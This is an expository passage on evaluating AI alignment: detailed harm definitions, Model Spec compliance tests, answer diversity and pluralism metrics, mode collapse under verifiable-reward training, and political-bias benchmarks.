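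More detailed definitions can remove much of the disagreement. Berlin and Swanda at Cisco replaced one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with long documents that specify how to decide disputed cases. Their definition of harassment has more than 300 lines. With the short definitions, models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the model and category. With the long ones, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and the largest reduction was 57-fold. Models also applied the long documents more consistently than people did. For nonviolent crime, three models disagreed on 84 conversations per 1,000, while three people reading the same document disagreed on 301.

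This is strong evidence that a detailed text can establish a single interpretation. But somebody has to choose that interpretation, for example by deciding whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. Berlin and Swanda's sources contradicted one another on this, so the team debated it and recorded a ruling. The method is a careful way of letting a chosen authority decide, and anyone who disagrees with the ruling will see the same mistake every time it is applied.

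### Can a procedure make an answer correct?

A fair procedure could be said to produce correct answers in two ways. First, a vote can be good evidence about a fact, because a majority corrects many independent mistakes. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on this idea, known as epistemic democracy, and add that a more diverse group is less likely to overlook something important. In this case, the procedure helps people find an answer that was already correct before they voted.

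The other possibility is that nothing is correct until the procedure has produced a result. Neither side of the road is the right one to drive on until a country chooses, and after that, driving on the other side is a mistake. Similarly, if a school's rules let its council choose between the students' timetable and the staff's, the council's choice becomes the correct timetable to print. Defenders of this view can add that, where no independent standard exists, "correct" can't mean anything more than "chosen by the procedure".

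But a student who loses the vote can turn up at the official time and still consistently believe that the timetable is bad. The vote made the timetable legitimate, which gave the student a reason to comply, but it didn't show that the student's standard was mistaken. Also, if winning under any reasonable procedure made a reply the best, then A, B and C would all be the best reply in the example with 23 voters. A defender of this view could say that only the procedure people agreed on beforehand counts. That works for the council, but annotators rarely agree on a voting rule before they compare replies, and few of them know which rule the developer will use.

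Legitimacy also requires more than counting votes correctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that deciding what a contested word means is a use of power. When a model settles the meaning, that power moves from publicly accountable people, such as judges and legislators, to those who design and deploy the model. OpenAI is open about this kind of authority, saying in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models should obey the Model Spec and the people entitled to instruct them, in a set order of authority, even if others object to the outcome.

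The case for letting a vote determine what is correct is strongest for arbitrary conventions and weakest for facts, since no vote can make a false statement accurate. For a criterion such as respectfulness, a vote can settle how a system will behave, but the outvoted side may still have a point. It can therefore make sense to use different procedures for different criteria, with experts checking accuracy and the people affected judging respect. List and Pettit's theorem does not rule this out, because it gives up systematicity.

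### What a proof can certify

A verifier can certify that 1313 meets the students' standard but fails the staff's. Both groups can accept both findings because each finding names its standard. They would start arguing again only if the verifier called 1313 acceptable without naming a standard.

A verifier can also certify that someone followed a stated rule. Anyone with the 23 ballots can recount them and confirm that C wins the Borda count. The recount doesn't show that Borda was the right rule, or that the right 23 people voted.

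OpenAI, for example, tests its own models against a named standard, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test conversations, each with a short rubric for one point in the spec. A grader model reads the spec, the rubric and the response, then rates the response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the response counts as compliant if the median rating is at least 6. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

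In one test, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The test measures compliance with the Model Spec, which ranks the developer's instruction above the user's, so only a response with a single haiku complies, even though the user may reasonably call it a bad answer. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important or common each situation is. The scores also depend on how one grader model interprets the spec, although the rubrics leave less room for interpretation.

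In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan calls results like these behavioural evidence and asks developers to also publish process evidence, which shows what they did to make a model follow its specification. For example, a hardware-signed record could prove that the instructions a company gives its deployed model match the ones it has published. Such a check would address problems like the one in July 2025, when an unauthorised change to its instructions led xAI's chatbot Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments.

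Most process evidence is weaker than a signed record. A developer may describe a review that never took place, and outsiders often can't check whether it did. Chan also warns that pressure to show compliance could make specifications worse, because a developer can raise its score by making a rule vaguer or by leaving out behaviour that is hard to achieve.

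## Checking the range of answers a model gives

A verifier that inspects one output at a time can't show how varied a model's answers are. In the exam timetable example, it accepts every output from model A, which always answers 1212, and from model B, which gives each of the 24 valid timetables equally often. Checking more outputs won't distinguish the models, because the verifier reports only the share of acceptable outputs, which is 100% for both.

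A model can also take sides without failing a check. Suppose a town is debating whether to ban cars from its centre, and residents ask two models for essays about it. One model always argues for the ban, and the other argues for each side half the time. A teacher who marks each essay for accuracy and clarity could give both models full marks every time.

It is often harmless for a model to repeat the same answer. A school, for example, needs only one timetable. But a teacher who asks for 30 practice problems needs them to differ, and a model whose answers always favor a proposed ban could influence a town's decision if enough residents use it.

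### Requirements on many outputs

A model gives output y for input x with probability P(y | x). The share of acceptable outputs is the sum of P(y | x) over all y in R(x), and the range of answers depends on how that total is divided among those outputs. A requirement about range must therefore apply to a set of outputs or to the whole distribution, for example "no timetable appears more than 10% of the time".

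One simple measure is the probability that two correct answers differ. If q₁, q₂, ... are the shares of a model's correct answers that go to each distinct solution, then

diversity = 1 − Σ qᵢ².

Model A scores 0 and model B scores 1 − 1/24, or about 0.96. Two outputs are usually enough to tell these models apart, because B gives the same answer twice only one time in 24.

Measuring a share precisely takes many more. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model argues for the car ban, and samples n essays in separate conversations. If the true share is p and the share in the sample is p̂, Hoeffding's inequality gives

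Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For a margin t of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. That requires n ≥ ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so the auditor needs 738 essays. Deciding whether one essay is acceptable takes only one check. Halving the margin raises the number to 2,952. For a benchmark of 60 questions, the auditor needs 44,280 essays, or 93,420 if all 60 estimates must be within the margin at once. Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and the approximation that pollsters use gives 385 essays per question instead of 738.

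Weaker claims take less work to check. If a model argues against the ban at least 5% of the time, a sample of 59 essays has a 95% chance of including such an argument. An auditor who only needs the average chance of a repeat can estimate it to within 5 percentage points by picking 738 questions at random from a large pool and sampling two answers to each.

A grader also has to decide which view each essay takes. If the grader wrongly labels 5% of the essays as favouring the ban, the estimate will be 5 percentage points too high, no matter how many essays the auditor collects.

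### Three kinds of pluralism

The right range of answers depends on what the model is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable views in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs two measures, coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of the reasonable views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the views in the answer that are reasonable. If there are five reasonable views and an answer presents four views, three of them reasonable, its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. With coverage alone, an answer could get a perfect score by including every view, reasonable or not.

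A model shows steerable pluralism when it adopts a stated view on request. To test this, an auditor can ask the model to answer from each view on a list, have people or a model score how faithfully each answer reflects the view, and average the scores.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. If G(y) is the share of the population that gives answer y, one measure of the mismatch is

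distance = ½ Σ |P(y | x) − G(y)|.

If 60% of a town's residents support a ban and 40% oppose it, the distance between their views and the answers of a model that always supports it is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. This means 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match the residents' split.

The aims conflict when a model needs a default. A model that always presents both sides has full coverage, but if each resident gave only one view, its distance from the town is 1, the maximum. A model that matches the town gives one view per answer, so each answer covers only half the views. A user who asks for the case against the ban also wants only one side. One product can serve all three aims by switching between them on request, but an auditor has to know which aim applies to each request.

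The three aims also require different numbers of answers. An auditor can measure coverage from one answer and steering from one answer per view, though more answers would show how consistent the model is. Only the third aim needs hundreds of answers to each question.

Sorensen and colleagues also compared several models before and after alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and suit human preferences. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is also 0 for a perfect match, to measure how far the models' answers to multiple-choice surveys were from people's. The distance rose after alignment for nearly all the models. For Gemma 7B, the distance from US answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52.

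*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that open-ended answers also become less varied after alignment, mostly because alignment removes irrelevant or unhelpful content and merges several views into one longer answer. This can't explain the survey results, because a model can't merge views when it has to pick one option.

Models also vary in how far a user can steer them. *POW* (2025) gave 27 models different roles and mapped the political positions they would take. Each model covered between 1% and 67% of the map, and seven covered more than half. The test shows which positions a model will express, but not whether people who hold those positions would recognise the model's version of them.

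### How many viewpoints an answer covers

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage with 1,208 people in the United States. Each person wrote their own view on three of 60 questions, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other people's statements. A program grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

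The eight models each covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on average. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score about 17%. Together, the eight models covered only 69%.

An answer can score low even when it covers the views of most people. On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws and one mixed position would score 2/6, or 33%, although about 66% of participants held one of those two views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version of the score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. The models averaged 48% on that version. A model that always covered only the largest group's view would score 52%, so most models sometimes missed that view.

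To avoid repeating the survey for every new model, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on 15 of the questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores. But each comparison replaced only one model's human ratings and kept those of the other seven, which pushes the correlation up. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, moves from seventh place in the human ranking to first. The automated version is not yet a good substitute for asking people.

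*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once a user had stated a belief. A test that uses only neutral questions may therefore overstate how many views models cover in real conversations.

### How training against a checker narrows the answers

Training can narrow the range of answers a model gives even when the checker rewards every correct answer equally. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. A appears in twice as many samples as B, so training reinforces it twice as much. In a simplified version of training, each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If an update adds 0.1 to B's score, it adds 0.2 to A's. A was twice as likely as B before the update and is 2 × e^0.1, or about 2.2, times as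 likely after it. The next update widens the gap further.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested this on five kinds of task with many solutions. One was to colour a network so that neighbours differ, which is the exam timetable problem in another form. Their verifier reports whether an answer is correct and also which solution it is, so they could apply the diversity formula directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three standard methods, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task. On Python problems, the model had solved 73 of 128 in more than one way before training. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

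Leading models also repeat themselves on these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 network problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. Even with 512 attempts at each Python problem, it found only one to four solutions out of several hundred. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the same model before its training, so these figures don't show what caused the repetition. Merging several views into one answer can't be the cause, though, because each answer is a single solution.

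Losing diversity in its answers can reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but can lower the chance of solving it at least once in many attempts. Most updates come from problems the model can already solve, and they concentrate its answers on the approaches it already favours. When training used only problems that the model had failed in every sampled attempt, its rate of solving hard benchmark problems at least once in 256 attempts rose above that of the original model.

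d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is to save one example of each correct solution that the model finds and to keep training on all the saved solutions equally. With a small model, this raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 90% compared with a standard method, and the model's answers were spread over about 1.9 times as many solutions. The remedy can't preserve a solution that the model never finds. It also needs a verifier that can tell solutions apart, which is easy for timetables but hard for essays.

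### The Artificial Hivemind

To compare open-ended answers, researchers usually convert each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how similar the lists are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 70 models, sampling 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

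Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas would be. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of the original answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for all pairs under one sampling method, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than their reference point suggests. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say that the reference point is not a matched baseline.

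Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. This is strong evidence of repetition, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that AI had written most of it. Without a reliable human sample, we can't tell whether the models give a narrower range of answers than people do or have just learned a popular metaphor.

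Simple instructions help somewhat. When the prompt described the model as a poet known for unexpected imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good.

The concern extends beyond metaphors to disputed words. If many models interpret such a word the same way, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call monoculture, users won't find the other readings by switching models.

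### Testing for political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares two outputs at a time. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests about US politics, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the grader and applies three criteria:

- For even-handedness, it compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two responses. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.
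- For opposing perspectives, it looks for counterarguments, caveats and statements of uncertainty. The instructions in Anthropic's code repository use a scale from 1, for a direct and confident argument, to 5, for a response so hedged that its position is hard to find.
- For refusals, it checks whether the model declined to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

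Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of responses was even-handed. People agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But if each grader calls 90% of pairs even-handed, they will agree on 82% by chance, so 92% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.56. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

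OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. OpenAI instructs the grader, GPT-5 thinking, to penalise five kinds of political bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason. The grader lists the problems of each kind, scores each kind, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

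This grader assesses one response at a time, so OpenAI can detect uneven treatment only by comparing average scores across the five versions. Charged liberal questions raised the bias scores more than charged conservative ones did. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, of which o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107) scored worst. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a small bias or a strict grader.

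OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure partly reflects how rarely people ask about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

Both companies rely on model graders, which may have their own leanings. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models that give balanced answers to disputed questions often take a definite side when used as judges.

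Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people instead. They define a neutral answer as one that opposing sides approve of equally, provided that no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 disputed issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings included:

| Answer by GPT-5.4 | Rating from the conservative side | Rating from the liberal side |
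|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each side approved of the balanced answer almost as much as one that presented only its own case, although on abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Liberals approved of the default answers from Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did, while the two groups' approval of Grok's was similar on average.

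Approval and coverage can conflict. Adding a minority view to an answer never lowers its coverage score, but it can make the answer longer and less popular with people who don't hold that view. A developer who maximises approval may therefore leave out views that few people hold.

### False balance, disputed lists and popular errors

Showing several views can make a false claim look respectable. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their definition of a reasonable answer doesn't remove it. An answer qualifies if suggestive evidence supports it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. If enough people believe that antibiotics cure colds, that belief could qualify. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has and allow extra restrictions, such as safety.

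It is safer to check the facts first and require a range of views only on what remains open. Stray and colleagues similarly chose to ask whether people favour carbon taxes, but not whether the climate is changing. Most policy questions mix facts and values, so a checker should still reject a false claim about what a carbon tax would do, whichever side makes it.

Another objection is that the list of reasonable views is disputed. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that the list depends on who proposed the views, who judged them, and how the judges' disagreements were handled. The score also depends on how finely the list divides opinion. If somebody merged the four viewpoints missing from the gun control answer into two, the same answer's coverage would rise from 2/6 to 2/4. An auditor has to choose a list, but can publish it and report the score under rival lists.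 If a model covers more than its competitors under all of them, its lead doesn't depend on any one list.

Matching a population also means repeating its mistakes. If 30% of people think antibiotics cure colds, a perfectly matched model will tell 30% of its users that they do. That is useful to a researcher who wants to predict survey answers before paying for a survey, but dangerous in medical advice. For advice, a developer can remove the unacceptable answers and match the population only on the rest. Suppose 40% of residents support a car ban, 40% oppose it, and 20% give an answer based on a false belief about the law. The target would then be an even split between support and opposition.

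Residents might favour the ban by 60 to 40 while shopkeepers oppose it by 80 to 20. An auditor can tell from 738 essays which group a model resembles, but someone must still decide which group it should resemble.
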